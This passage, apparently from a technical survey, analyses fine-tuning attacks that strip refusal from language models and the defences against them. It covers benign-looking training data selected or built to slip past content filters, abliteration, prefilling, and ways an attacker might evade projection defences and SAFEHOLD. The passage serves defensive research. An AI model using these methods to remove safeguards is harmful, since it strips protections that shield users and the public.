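Some of the damage may come from unstable training rather than from the data. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca with a higher learning rate and smaller batches, the share of harmful responses generally rose. A small batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient, and a high learning rate takes large steps along that estimate, including any noise that weakens refusal. More passes over the data did not necessarily increase the harm, perhaps because the overfitted model became worse at answering anything.

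Hsu and colleagues trained the same model on Alpaca with a higher learning rate, much smaller batches and five passes. The average harmfulness grade reached 2.25 on the 1-to-5 scale, compared with 1.79 in Qi and colleagues' standard run. The difference is in the expected direction, but the comparison is imperfect because Hsu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters while Qi and colleagues trained all the weights. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Hsu and colleagues found that training on Alpaca raised attack success by only about three percentage points at a suitable learning rate. A higher rate removed much more of the model's safety but also made it much less useful.

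A customer or provider can avoid some accidental damage by using a moderate learning rate and larger batches. Averaging the weights over many training steps might also help, since it would cancel some of the noise.

Even with the same training settings, harmless examples can cause almost no damage or nearly as much as openly harmful data would, depending on which examples are chosen.

### Selecting the harmless examples that do most damage

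He, Xia and Henderson (2024) proposed a way to find such examples. Their method searches an ordinary dataset for the examples most similar to a set of harmful examples and least similar to a set of safe ones. It measures similarity by comparing either the model's internal vectors or the gradients the examples produce.

Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, replaced similarity to harmful data with a search for outliers. Both methods can be understood through the same approximation. If training takes one small step of size η on an example z, the loss on another example z′ falls by about

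η ⟨∇ℓ(z), ∇ℓ(z′)⟩.

If z′ is harmful, a large value means that training on the harmless example z makes the harmful answer more likely. He and colleagues use the gradient version of their method to find such examples. Guan and colleagues instead set z′ = z, which gives the squared length of the example's own gradient, ‖∇ℓ(z)‖², and requires no harmful reference set. They hypothesize that harmful examples are outliers for a safety-trained model, so training on harmless outliers may change it in the same way. The argument is loose because two examples can be unusual in unrelated ways.

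Over 90% of the examples selected by the first version of the score had very short answers. Training on them weakened refusal, again probably because it concentrated the change on the first few tokens, but the resulting model's answers were too short to be of much practical use. Guan and colleagues therefore adjusted the score to favour longer answers.

They used each method to select 100 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, then trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on those examples. The table gives the average harmfulness grade on 330 harmful prompts and the MT-Bench score for general conversation.

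| Training data | Harm, Alpaca | Harm, Dolly | MT-Bench, Alpaca | MT-Bench, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 | 3.92 | 3.36 |
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 | 3.61 | 2.91 |
| 100 similar to harmful data | 3.52 | 3.40 | 4.06 | 4.01 |
| 100 outliers | 3.47 | 3.71 | 3.85 | 3.48 |

The original model had a harmfulness grade of 1.18 and an MT-Bench score of 5.40. Training on 100 openly harmful examples raised the grade to 3.55, so both selection methods did about as much damage as openly harmful data. The two methods differ much less from each other than either does from random selection.

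Guo and colleagues severely damaged Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by fine-tuning it on 100 random examples, so 100 ordinary examples are not safe for every model.

An attacker doesn't need the target model's weights to choose outliers. Examples that Guan and colleagues selected with Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened the safety of Qwen-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Ministral-8B, Llama-3-8B, and the 13B and 70B versions of Llama-2. Much of the harm remained after further training on 2,000 examples of ordinary instructions or clinical questions, and it faded more slowly than the harm from He and colleagues' selection.

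The selected examples were also effective when they made up only 1% of a set of about 2,000, particularly with small batches. On their own, they did the most damage at around 50 to 100 examples. Adding more reduced the harm, perhaps because the later ones had less to do with refusal. Lisa, the defence that alternates between customer data and safety data, did not easily prevent the damage, but adding as few as five safety examples consistently reduced it.

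### Training a model to answer what it would have refused

More recent work constructs the harmless data instead of selecting it. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that harmful and harmless training can both teach a model to answer requests it used to refuse. If a safety-trained model wrongly refuses a harmless request because it sounds dangerous, training it on a good answer also teaches it to refuse less. The question is whether it then also refuses fewer requests that really are harmful.

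In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions with alarming words added and the original harmless answers kept. When four such words always came at the end of the instruction, the model refused 94% of the training prompts before fine-tuning, and attack success on harmful prompts was 5% afterward. When the same four words were scattered through the instruction, the model refused 91% of the training prompts before fine-tuning, but attack success afterward was 69%.

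Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to a shortcut. If the alarming words always appear in the same place, the model can learn to ignore words in that place and still refuse harmful requests. If they can appear anywhere, it has to learn to refuse less in general. The attack also works well only if the model initially refuses enough of the training prompts. With a single scattered word, the model refused only 33% of them, and attack success after training was 11%.

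These results come from single runs, and the attack success rate counts every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, which can overstate harm. However, the gap between 5% and 69% is too large to dismiss for either reason.

The main dataset, SafeOff, pairs the original harmless answers with instructions that have been entirely rewritten so that the model is likely to refuse them. Across three models and three sets of harmful prompts, training on SafeOff substantially increased harmfulness, and the increase was greater when SafeOff examples made up a larger share of the training data. Mixing in ordinary examples only partly reduced the effect.

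The finding also matters for legitimate customers. A hospital or a security company might want to correct a model that refuses ordinary questions about drugs or malware, and its training data would likewise teach the model to answer questions it used to refuse. Whether this weakens refusal more broadly presumably depends on whether the model can learn to limit the change to the customer's subject.

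Li, Liu and colleagues tested another attack that uses only ten harmless question-and-answer pairs on everyday topics. It overfits the model in two stages, using the same questions with different answers. With no defence in place, refusal fell from 74% to 6% on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 100% to 22% on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Since the attack depends on overfitting, a provider might prevent it by limiting repeated passes over a tiny dataset or by watching for an unusually low training loss.

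### Passing a content filter

The identity-shifting examples passed every moderation system that Qi and colleagues tried, including a GPT-4 judge that had flagged all 100 of their openly harmful examples. Guan and colleagues' outliers also received much lower toxicity scores and far fewer flags than a standard harmful dataset. The SafeOff examples all pass the safety classifier WildGuard because Wang and colleagues removed the roughly 8.7% that it labeled harmful.

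These results show that a filter can't predict the effect of training from the content of the examples alone. A provider could still detect SafeOff data by running the customer's prompts through the original model and looking for an unusually high refusal rate, which SafeOff examples have by design. This check would probably miss persona examples and outliers.

Training data passing a filter is no evidence that it will defeat a projection, because a filter checks the text, while a projection acts on the activations, gradients or weight changes that the text produces.

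### Direct tests of projection on ordinary data

Hsu and colleagues tested Safe LoRA on harmless as well as harmful data. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on about 50,000 Alpaca examples and compared Safe LoRA with SafeInstr and BEA, two defences that add safety examples to the training data.

| Method | Harmfulness grade | Attack success | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 2.25 | 86.67% | 5.06 |
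| SafeInstr | 2.04 | 80% | 5.64 |
| BEA | 2.56 | 83.33% | 5.37 |
| Safe LoRA | 1.09 | 6.67% | 5.62 |

Safe LoRA removed almost all the damage, and the model's conversation score rose. Hsu and colleagues think the other defences failed because a few safety examples had little effect in such a large dataset.

The attack success rates probably overstate the original damage. After ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, 86.67% of replies contained no refusal keyword, but the average grade of 2.25 implies that many of those replies were not very harmful. All four rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests they came from 30 prompts rather than the full 330. The improvement in the average grade is the better evidence that Safe LoRA worked.

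Fine-tuning on harmless dialogue summaries weakened safety less. Attack success on Llama-2 was 3.03% before training, 9.70% after ordinary LoRA and 3.94% with Safe LoRA, and the word overlap with reference summaries rose slightly, from 49.57% to 50.96%. On Llama-3, Safe LoRA lowered attack success only from 7.27% to 6.97%, while word overlap fell from 49.04% to 47.64%.

SaLoRA prevented most of the safety damage from training on Alpaca in its developers' tests, and GuardSpace kept harmful scores low after training on clean maths problems. Projection can therefore prevent accidental damage, but not reliably, since Safe LoRA barely improved the safety of the professional adapters that Arazzi and colleagues trained without safety examples.

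Nobody chose these datasets to weaken refusal, so training on them didn't particularly favor changes that get around the projection. Identity-shifting data and SafeOff reward compliance much more directly.

### Whether identity-shifting data survive projection

Hsu and colleagues did not test Safe LoRA on identity-shifting data. The main tests of GuardSpace by Zhang and colleagues and of SafeGrad by Yi and colleagues did not include such data either. The claims below about these defences are therefore inferences.

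Identity-shifting data seem difficult for GuardSpace to handle. Under GuardSpace, a training example can affect how the model responds to a harmful request only if the activations of the two overlap outside the span of the sampled prompts. A persona instruction that appears in both the training example and the harmful request could create this overlap, because it can change the activation of every token after it.

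Suppose a layer has three input dimensions and the sampled harmful prompts span the first two, which the projector removes. A harmless persona example used in training has the activation (0.2, 0.1, 0.9). A harmful request without the persona has the activation (0.8, 0.4, 0.1), so its inner product with the training example after projection is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If adding the persona instruction changes the request's activation to (0.8, 0.4, 0.9), that product rises ninefold to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Without projection it would be 1.01, so the projector removes only about a fifth of the training example's influence on the request.

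The size of this effect in a real model is unknown. Much of a harmful request's activation may stay within the sampled span whatever instruction precedes it, and GuardSpace did protect some kinds of prompt missing from its sample. To help estimate the effect, a researcher could run the same harmful prompts with and without a persona instruction and compare how much of each activation's energy lies outside the span.

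If the null space is exact, GuardSpace's guarantee still covers the sampled prompts in their original form. Someone who trained the model on persona data would therefore have to include the persona at test time to get harmful answers, at least for those prompts, as Qi and colleagues did.

The provider can see the standing instruction in the customer's data, so it could place that instruction before its own harmful prompts, record the new activations and add them to the sample. The projector would then delete more of what the persona examples share with harmful requests. However, honest customers also use standing instructions and might lose directions they need.

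SaLoRA probably protects less against identity-shifting data, because a shared persona increases the overlap between activations, and SaLoRA doesn't reduce that overlap. Its good results on Alpaca offer little reassurance, because ordinary examples don't train the model to start every reply by agreeing.

Safe LoRA does not use activations, so reusing the persona at test time gives an attacker no special advantage against it. Its effect depends on the direction and size of the finished update. Ten examples probably produce a fairly small update, which may be easy to repair, but the outcome would probably depend on the threshold, as it did for the harmful attacks in Lee and colleagues' tests.

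SafeGrad has a different gap, because trusted prompts without the persona instruction may show little conflict or drift if training changes the model's behaviour mainly under that instruction. The alignment gradient that SafeGrad adds at every step might still help, since ten safety examples greatly weakened the persona attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Trusted prompts that included the customer's standing instruction would be a better match.

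### Whether selected or constructed examples survive

Guan and colleagues tested Lisa and adding safety examples, but not projection, so we can again only infer how a projector would affect training on selected data. The effect probably depends on how the attacker chose the examples.

Examples that resemble harmful data should lose a lot to GuardSpace. If the resemblance is in the internal vectors, their activations probably lie close to the sampled harmful ones. If it is in the gradients, the same conclusion follows from the form of a gradient. For one token and one layer, the inner product of a harmless gradient δxᵀ and a harmful gradient δ′x′ᵀ is

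(δ·δ′)(x·x′).

A harmless example can therefore resemble a harmful one at that layer only if their activations overlap. When the harmful activation lies within the sampled span, so does the overlap, and the projector removes it. Selecting examples by similarity thus tends to favor those whose harmful effect GuardSpace is well suited to remove.

Outliers have no such tie to harmful prompts. For one token, Guan and colleagues' starting score is ‖δ‖²‖x‖², which is large whenever the error signal δ and the activation x are large, regardless of x's direction. More of an outlier's gradient may therefore survive the projection. An attack requires some gradient to survive, but the surviving part must also overlap with the part of a harmful prompt's activation that lies outside the span. Without a shared persona, that part may be small.

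SafeOff's examples are harmless in content, but the model initially processes them much like harmful requests, so their activations may overlap with the sampled span more than those of ordinary examples. If so, GuardSpace would remove much of what the model learns from them. From the remaining features, the model might learn only a narrow rule, like the shortcut in Wang and colleagues' experiment, which would leave refusal largely intact. Long training might still weaken refusal through the directions GuardSpace permits.

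That same overlap would disadvantage SaLoRA, which leaves it intact. Training on each SafeOff example also pushes the model from refusing toward answering. SaLoRA's results on openly harmful data may therefore predict its performance on SafeOff better than its results on Alpaca do.

Yi and colleagues found that the task and safety gradients do not conflict on average on harmless data, so SafeGrad's projection step should remove little from ordinary examples. It may also remove little from outliers, in which case most of the protection would have to come from SafeGrad's other part, the added alignment gradient. SafeOff trains directly against refusal, so it is more likely to produce a conflict that SafeGrad can detect.

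Safe LoRA could fail earlier, when the provider decides how many matrices to project. Hsu and colleagues treated a large distance between the original and projected updates as a sign of unsafe training. That distance was large after purely harmful training, so they projected every adapted matrix. On their similarity scale, where 1 means projection changes nothing, Llama-2 scored 0.45 after purely harmful training and 0.80 after training on Alpaca. If an update from selected harmless examples also scored around 0.80, a provider following this rule might project too few matrices, even if projecting all of them would have restored refusal.

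## Closed fine-tuning services and released weights

A projection is a step in a training program or an edit that a host makes before serving a model. Someone has to apply it, as with all the defences described so far, and an attacker who runs the training has no reason to. The projection produces ordinary weight matrices, and anyone who holds them can train them again without it. Whether an attack can survive a projection therefore matters only where the defender can still apply one.

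### What remains after merging

GuardSpace illustrates this best because its guarantee is the strongest. After training, the provider merges the frozen weights W′, the adapter BA and the projector P into one matrix,

W* = W′ + BAP.

If the null space is exact, W* gives the same outputs as the original W on the sampled prompts. But W* no longer contains a separate P that later updates must pass through. The next person can attach a new adapter and compute (W* + B₂A₂)x, where B₂A₂X need not be zero.

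Suppose a layer has two inputs, one output and the original weights (1, 0.5). A sampled harmful prompt has the activation (3, 4), so the output is 3 + 2 = 5, and the model refuses when this number is high. Fine-tuning with the projector P adds (0.8, −0.6), which is perpendicular to the activation. The merged weights are (1.8, −0.1), and the output is still 5.4 − 0.4 = 5. Someone who then trains without P can add (−0.6, −0.8). The weights become (1.2, −0.9), and the output falls to 3.6 − 3.6 = 0. Both updates have length 1, but the second lies entirely in the direction that P had protected.

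Releasing P as a separate part of the layer wouldn't help, since the recipient could delete it or train W′ directly. The other methods have the same limitation. SaLoRA's S also disappears in the merge, and a frozen layer stays fixed only because the training program skips it. SafeGrad adds nothing to the model's structure, and Safe LoRA edits one update but doesn't constrain the next one.

Projection no longer constrains fine-tuning once the weights are released, so a model that has been through a projected fine-tune should be about as easy to attack as the safety-trained model it came from. It might be somewhat easier or harder because its weights have changed, and only an experiment could measure the difference.

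### What the defender has to control

The host serves the weights W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + …, where W is the safety-trained matrix and each later term is an update someone has made to it. The null-space guarantee holds only if the sum of these updates maps X to zero. To ensure this, the defender must either project every update during training and prevent anyone else from changing the weights afterwards, or project the total update just before serving the model.

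The second option matters for hosts that serve adapters trained elsewhere. Li and colleagues, in their survey of fine-tuning security, treat publishing a harmful adapter on a sharing platform, for others to download and merge, as a separate route of attack. The host never sees the training data, but it can still apply Safe LoRA, which needs only the finished update and two reference models.

Other projections could also work here, although their developers designed them for use during training. A host that has GuardSpace's projector could replace the received update BA with BAP, which satisfies the null-space condition no matter how the adapter was trained. The host could apply SaLoRA's S in the same way, or discard the adapter's changes to chosen layers. SafeGrad would not work here because it needs the gradients from each training step.

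Applying the projector only after training can weaken an honest customer's fine-tuning more than applying it during training. In the introductory example, projecting the finished update (2, 1) cut the shift it produced on a customer's activation (5, 0) from 10 to 4. Training with the projector in place could have reached (2, −1.5), which is still perpendicular to the harmful activation (3, 4) but keeps the full shift of 10. An attacker who expects the projection can make the same adjustment by including a copy of the projector in their own training.

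A host also controls only its own copy. If the user still has the original adapter and can obtain the base model, they can run the unprojected version on their own hardware or with a less careful host.

### What services offer now

The main commercial example of a closed fine-tuning service is Google's, which made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026 (Google Cloud, *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*). Users supply the examples and can also set the number of passes over the data, scale the learning rate and choose the adapter's size (Google Cloud, *Tuning API*). Preference tuning, which trains on comparisons between replies, also lets users set the number of passes and the adapter size (Google Cloud, *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning*).

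Users of some models can also supply part of the objective. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes a service in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, the user's reward function scores them, and Google's system updates an adapter to make high-scoring answers more likely. Google then deploys the tuned model to an endpoint in the user's project. Because Google runs both the training and the serving, it could apply a projection at either stage, but the documentation doesn't mention one.

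Microsoft also keeps control of the weights in its serverless service, where customers can't download the model they have fine-tuned. According to its 2025 documentation, Microsoft screens the training data, stops the job if it finds too much harmful content, and tests the finished model for harmful responses before making it available. Researchers have built training sets that pass data screening but still weaken a model's refusal of harmful requests.

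OpenAI is withdrawing its self-serve fine-tuning service, the kind that Qi and colleagues attacked in 2023. It closed the service on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not recently run a fine-tuned model. The remaining customers won't be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will be on 14 January. A closed provider can therefore end access to a fine-tuned model, which nobody can do once the weights are public.

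Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker* gives users much more control. It is a paid service for training open-weight models, some with more than a trillion parameters. Users write the training loop and the loss function, and the company's computers carry out the computation. The service trains LoRA adapters, which users can download.

The table compares who controls each part of the process.

| | Closed service | User-written training with export | Released weights |
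|---|---|---|---|
| Data | User, sometimes after screening | User | User |
| Loss | Provider, though some services accept a reward function | User | User |
| Optimiser | Provider, with some settings open to the user | User decides, provider runs it | User |
| Training length | User, within the provider's limits | User | User |
| Adapter | Provider builds and keeps it | Provider builds it, user can download it | User |
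| Deployment | Provider | Provider or user | User |
| Where the provider can enforce a projection | During training and before serving | On its own computers only | Nowhere |

A service like Tinker could insert a projection, because its computers calculate the gradients and apply the updates. But the service would then no longer run exactly the computation the user asked for. The projection would also do little to stop a determined attacker, who could download the same open-weight base model and train it elsewhere.

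If a provider ran the training with GuardSpace and then let the customer download the merged weights, the model would behave just as it had on the provider's endpoint. The guarantee would lapse only when somebody trained the model again. A provider that exports adapters but writes the training program itself can therefore still protect customers from accidental damage, as long as they don't train the model further.

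### Chained jobs and user-defined rewards

Even in a closed service, some features that customers value can weaken a projection. One is continuous tuning, in which a new job starts from a model that an earlier job produced. Google Cloud offers it for supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash and also lets users follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. A limit on passes per job may do little, because a user can run several jobs in a row.

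The choice of reference model also matters when customers chain fine-tuning jobs. SafeGrad penalises movement away from a reference model. If the provider resets that reference to the customer's latest checkpoint before each job, the penalty ignores earlier drift, and each job may move the model a little further from the safety-trained one. Suppose each job can lower the refusal rate by at most two percentage points relative to its reference. Ten jobs could then lower it by 20 points with resets, but by only two if the reference is always the safety-trained model.

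Safe LoRA should likewise measure the update from the safety-trained weights rather than from the last checkpoint. An exact null space avoids the problem because if each update satisfies ΔW X = 0, so does their sum. But with an approximate null space, the small changes allowed in each job can add up.

The main tests of projection used supervised fine-tuning, so they have not covered user-defined rewards. An attacker could write a reward that favours compliance without submitting any harmful answers. GuardSpace's constraint doesn't depend on the loss, so it would still keep responses to the sampled prompts fixed. SafeGrad could still compare the reward-based gradient with its safety gradient.

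Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces, so such an attack may make little progress at first against a model that nearly always refuses. This protection weakens if the user can first run a supervised job that makes refusal less likely. These are inferences from how the methods work, and the documentation doesn't describe what safeguards Google applies to reward functions.

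### SAFEHOLD: repeating the safety lesson at every step

A provider can also use its control of training in ways other than projection. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAFEHOLD, a defence for models that write code. The provider adds two safety losses to the customer's loss at every step, without deleting anything from the update.

The method grew out of two observations about models fine-tuned on harmful data. First, the models complied with at least 97% of one set of harmful coding requests, but simple classifiers could still use the models' internal vectors to separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Second, models often began to refuse and then gave harmful content. One fine-tuned model was at least 90% likely to open with a refusal on 32 requests, but 22 of them still led to a harmful continuation. So protecting only the first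 token, where projection defences can offer their clearest guarantee, may not be enough.

Before training, the provider chooses eight harmful prompts and writes one standard refusal. For each prompt i, it records the original model's probabilities qᵢ for the first token of the reply. Training then minimises

L = L_user + 0.6 L_anchor + L_path.

L_anchor is the average KL divergence between the current first-token probabilities and qᵢ, and it keeps the model's initial choice close to the original. L_path is the usual imitation loss on every token of the standard refusal, and it trains the model to complete the refusal.

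Tian and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They trained each model for two passes over 300 harmful examples, with no useful data mixed in. A separate model graded their answers to three sets of harmful coding requests. The table shows averages over the five models. HumanEval measures the share of programming problems a model solves, and over-refusal is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts it refuses.

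| Method | Attack success | Over-refusal | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, no defence | 95.1% | 59.0% | 38.2% |
| Safety Bottleneck Regularization | 73.1% | – | 36.8% |
| Lisa | 47.4% | – | – |
| SAFEHOLD | 23.1% | 2.7% | 48.4% |

SAFEHOLD left the models safer than they were before the attack. The original models answered about half of the harmful requests, so the eight safety prompts evidently served as extra safety training. With SAFEHOLD, average attack success was about 10% on Llama-3.2-3B and 39% on Mistral-7B.

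Safety Bottleneck Regularization did far worse in this test than in the one by Lu and colleagues, where harmful scores stayed below 6%. Tian and colleagues used a harsher attack, in which all of the data was harmful, and their own implementation of the method. But the result also fits the method's main weakness, that it leaves later tokens unconstrained. When Tian and colleagues removed L_path from SAFEHOLD and kept only the first-token anchor, average attack success was 71.9%, almost the same as with Safety Bottleneck Regularization. With L_path alone, it was 43.3%.

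Some other results are harder to explain. The undefended models refused 59% of harmless prompts while complying with 95% of harmful requests, which casts some doubt on the over-refusal measure. SAFEHOLD was also very sensitive to the weight on L_path. On DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, average attack success was 70% at half the default weight, 35% at the default and 59% at double the default. It's unclear why doubling a loss that teaches refusal would make a model comply more often. The ablation runs used a single random seed, so chance may account for some of the difference.

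The experiments also don't show how SAFEHOLD compares with projection, since the five rival defences tested didn't include Safe LoRA, SaLoRA, GuardSpace or SafeGrad. The main results don't show how well a customer's model could learn a useful task, because the submitted data didn't contain one. SAFEHOLD may also need a lot of compute, since each update processed eight safety prompts along with one of the user's examples.

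Tian and colleagues report no adaptive attack. Their closest test compares training lengths. Average attack success fell from 36.3% after one pass over the harmful data to 23.1% after two, with a drop on every model and test set. Longer training helped the defense because each additional harmful step came with additional safety training. This is evidence that an attacker can't defeat SAFEHOLD just by requesting another pass, at least within the amount of training tested.

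An attacker who knew the design would more likely change the data than train for longer. The eight safety prompts all use the same plain standing instruction, so an attacker could teach the model to comply only under a different persona or in a format that the prompts don't contain. The safety losses might then stay low while the model becomes more compliant in other contexts. SafeGrad has a similar gap, but nobody has tested this attack on either method.

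SAFEHOLD also needs the same control as projection. Someone who obtains the finished weights can train them with L_user alone.

### Building resistance into the released weights

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer add a projection or a safety loss to fine-tuning runs. The remaining safeguards are partly legal. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, for example, sets conditions for using its model weights and any modified version. Such conditions may deter a company from harmful fine-tuning, but they do not technically prevent it.

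Other defences try to make the weights themselves resistant before release. *A Few Steps Further* sorts 15 of these methods into two strategies. Anchoring methods try to prevent harmful training from making progress, while self-destruction methods let it proceed but try to make the model useless as a result. In both, the developer prepares for a limited version of the attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulation. The attacker then sees the released weights and can go beyond what the developer prepared for.

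The study tested this simply by continuing to train. It applied six defences to Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B-β. Four are anchoring methods. Vaccine and Booster also appeared in the comparison by Lu and colleagues, VAA trains the model to keep its safe answers when its weights shift, and the fourth is adapted from research on making models forget dangerous knowledge. The other two aim to make the model self-destruct. CTRAP simulates a harmful training step and teaches the resulting model to produce an error token on ordinary dialogue, and SDD teaches the model to answer harmful prompts with fluent but irrelevant text.

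Each defended model then went through three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, at three learning rates, which gave 72 runs. The StrongREJECT judge scored the answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they were for the harmful request. In every run, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Scores rose by 0.372 on average, and by 0.022 to 0.520 in individual runs.

In some cases the defences made almost no difference. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. In most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model, so the defences often did little to delay it.

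However, the attacker also needs a capable model. The study measured capability as average accuracy on 600 multiple-choice questions. The table shows four runs at the highest learning rate.

| Defence and model | Harmfulness during the attack | Capability at release | Capability at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine, Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 | 0.537 |
| CTRAP, Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 | 0.501 |
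| VAA, Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.255 |
| VAA, Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 | 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine succeeded, making the model more harmful and more capable. Under CTRAP, the model lost some ability but was still harmful and fairly useful. VAA reduced ability more on Qwen3, where the final score was about what random guessing would get on four-option questions.

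The clear exception is VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness stayed low at every learning rate through all three passes. But the defence reduced Zephyr's starting capability from 0.664 to 0.425, and a longer attack might still have made the model harmful.

Each run used one random seed, and the attack used a single dataset and objective. These limits probably don't weaken the main conclusion much, because the attack didn't exploit how each defence worked, and an adaptive attacker could choose a better objective and train for longer. The study also used its capability questions to choose settings for four of the defences, so its results may overstate how capable those models were at release.

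### Removing refusal without fine-tuning

Attackers who hold the weights may not need to fine-tune them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two defences designed to withstand harmful training. TAR trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. SEAM, a self-destruction method, makes the gradients for harmful and useful tasks point in opposite directions, so that learning harmful tasks damages the model's useful abilities.

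Their main attack, abliteration, estimates a direction that refusal depends on and removes it from the weights, so it is itself a projection. Their other attack, prefilling, writes an agreeable opening to the model's reply and lets the model continue. Neither requires gradient training. The table shows attack success on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after abliteration.

| Defence | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
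|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

SEAM offered almost no protection on AdvBench and HarmBench. TAR seems to have held up better, but its figures are less certain. It already gave harmful answers to 29% of HarmBench prompts before any attack, and two sets of results for the same full search put the attack success rate on HarmBench after abliteration at 33% and 77%. TAR also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.0% to 47.4%.

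These figures count a prompt as a success if any of up to 96 variants of the attack worked on it. This is more generous to the attacker than allowing only one attempt, but someone with the weights can make as many attempts as they like. Prefilling alone was much less effective on this model, raising attack success by at most 9 percentage points for either defence, although it worked better on some smaller models.

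Kuo and colleagues also tried to repair the weakness by simulating abliteration while training the defence. On Llama-3.1-8B, this lowered abliteration's success rate from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning. When they combined it with TAR, abliteration succeeded 67% of the time and fine-tuning 43%, which was better than most alternatives but still far from safe. They argue that such defences suppress refusal failures without removing the harmful knowledge, so an attacker can keep looking for another way to reach it.

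Neither this study nor *A Few Steps Further* tested a projection defence. Both tested methods that try to leave lasting resistance in the weights, and they show how hard that is. After release, P, S and SafeGrad's gradient test have no effect if the recipient's training program omits them. A projection could still matter only if the recipient could not remove or bypass the part of the model that enforces it, which *Gradient Immunity* tries to ensure by protecting one component. Even a projection that governed every later weight update would not stop prefilling, which leaves the weights unchanged.

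## Gradient Immunity: releasing weights with one protected component

*Gradient Immunity*, posted in August 2026, tries to build null-space protection into a model before its release. The provider adds a fixed module after the last Transformer layer and releases the other weights for anyone to train. When someone trains on a harmful example, the module is meant to stop the gradient before it reaches the layers below. The team calls this a partially protected open-weight release and assumes the recipient leaves the module in place.

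Gradient Immunity describes itself as the first work, to its authors' knowledge, to use null-space methods to defend against fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues had already done so with GuardSpace in October 2025. But GuardSpace needs a provider who runs the training, so Gradient Immunity may still be the first to use these methods to protect released weights.

### How the cubic layer cancels gradients

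Let h be one token's hidden state after the last Transformer layer, written as a row of numbers. The Null Space Cubic Layer outputs

O(h) = ((hW)hᵀ)h.

W is a fixed projector, not one of the model's weight matrices. The provider builds it the same way as GuardSpace's P, but from the hidden states of harmful questions and answers. It equals VVᵀ, where the columns of V span the directions orthogonal to all these states, so hW = 0 for each such state h.

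The product (hW)hᵀ is a single number, s, so the layer changes only the length of h. Because W is a projector, s is the squared length of the part of h outside the span of the harmful states.

Let G be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the layer's output. The formula contains h three times, so the product rule gives three terms:

∂L/∂h = (Ghᵀ)(hWᵀ) + (hGᵀ)(hW) + (hWhᵀ)G.

W is symmetric, so hWᵀ equals hW and every term contains the factor hW. If hW = 0, the whole gradient is zero for any loss.

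In the introduction's two-dimensional example, a harmful prompt had the activation (3, 4). If that is its hidden state here, V is the single direction (0.8, −0.6). The state has no component along V, so s = 0 and no gradient passes. A customer's state of (5, 0) has a component of 4 along V, so s = 16 and the layer outputs (80, 0).

### The Inverse Adapter restores the gradient too

The rest of the model expects (5, 0), not (80, 0), so a second fixed component, the Inverse Adapter, undoes the scaling. If the cubic layer outputs y = sh, then yWyᵀ = s²(hWhᵀ) = s³, and the adapter can recover

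h = y(yWyᵀ)^(−1/3).

For y = (80, 0), yWyᵀ is 4,096. Its cube root is 16, and dividing by 16 gives (5, 0) again.

The recovery was almost exact in practice. On 500 harmless samples, the restored model's most likely next token always matched the original's. Accuracy on Alpaca questions was also unchanged, at 66.0% for Qwen3-14B and 60.0% for Llama-3.1-8B.

However, an exact inverse also undoes the gradient blocking. Together, the two components return h unchanged whenever s is above zero, so by the chain rule the gradient also passes through them unchanged. For example, when s is 0.0001, the Inverse Adapter enlarges some parts of the gradient by a factor of 10,000 before the cubic layer shrinks them by the same factor.

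When s is exactly zero, the cubic layer blocks the gradient, but it also outputs zero for every such state, so no inverse can recover the original state. The formulas can therefore block the gradient or preserve the model's output on a given state, but not both.

The version that the team tested gets around this with a separate rule in the training code. It computes the norm ratio

r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

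and sets the gradient to zero whenever r(h) is at or below a threshold τ. In the example, (3, 4) has a ratio of 0 and (5, 0) has a ratio of 0.8. A related harmful prompt with the state (4, 3) has a ratio of 0.28, so a threshold of 0.3 would block both harmful prompts and let the customer's example through.

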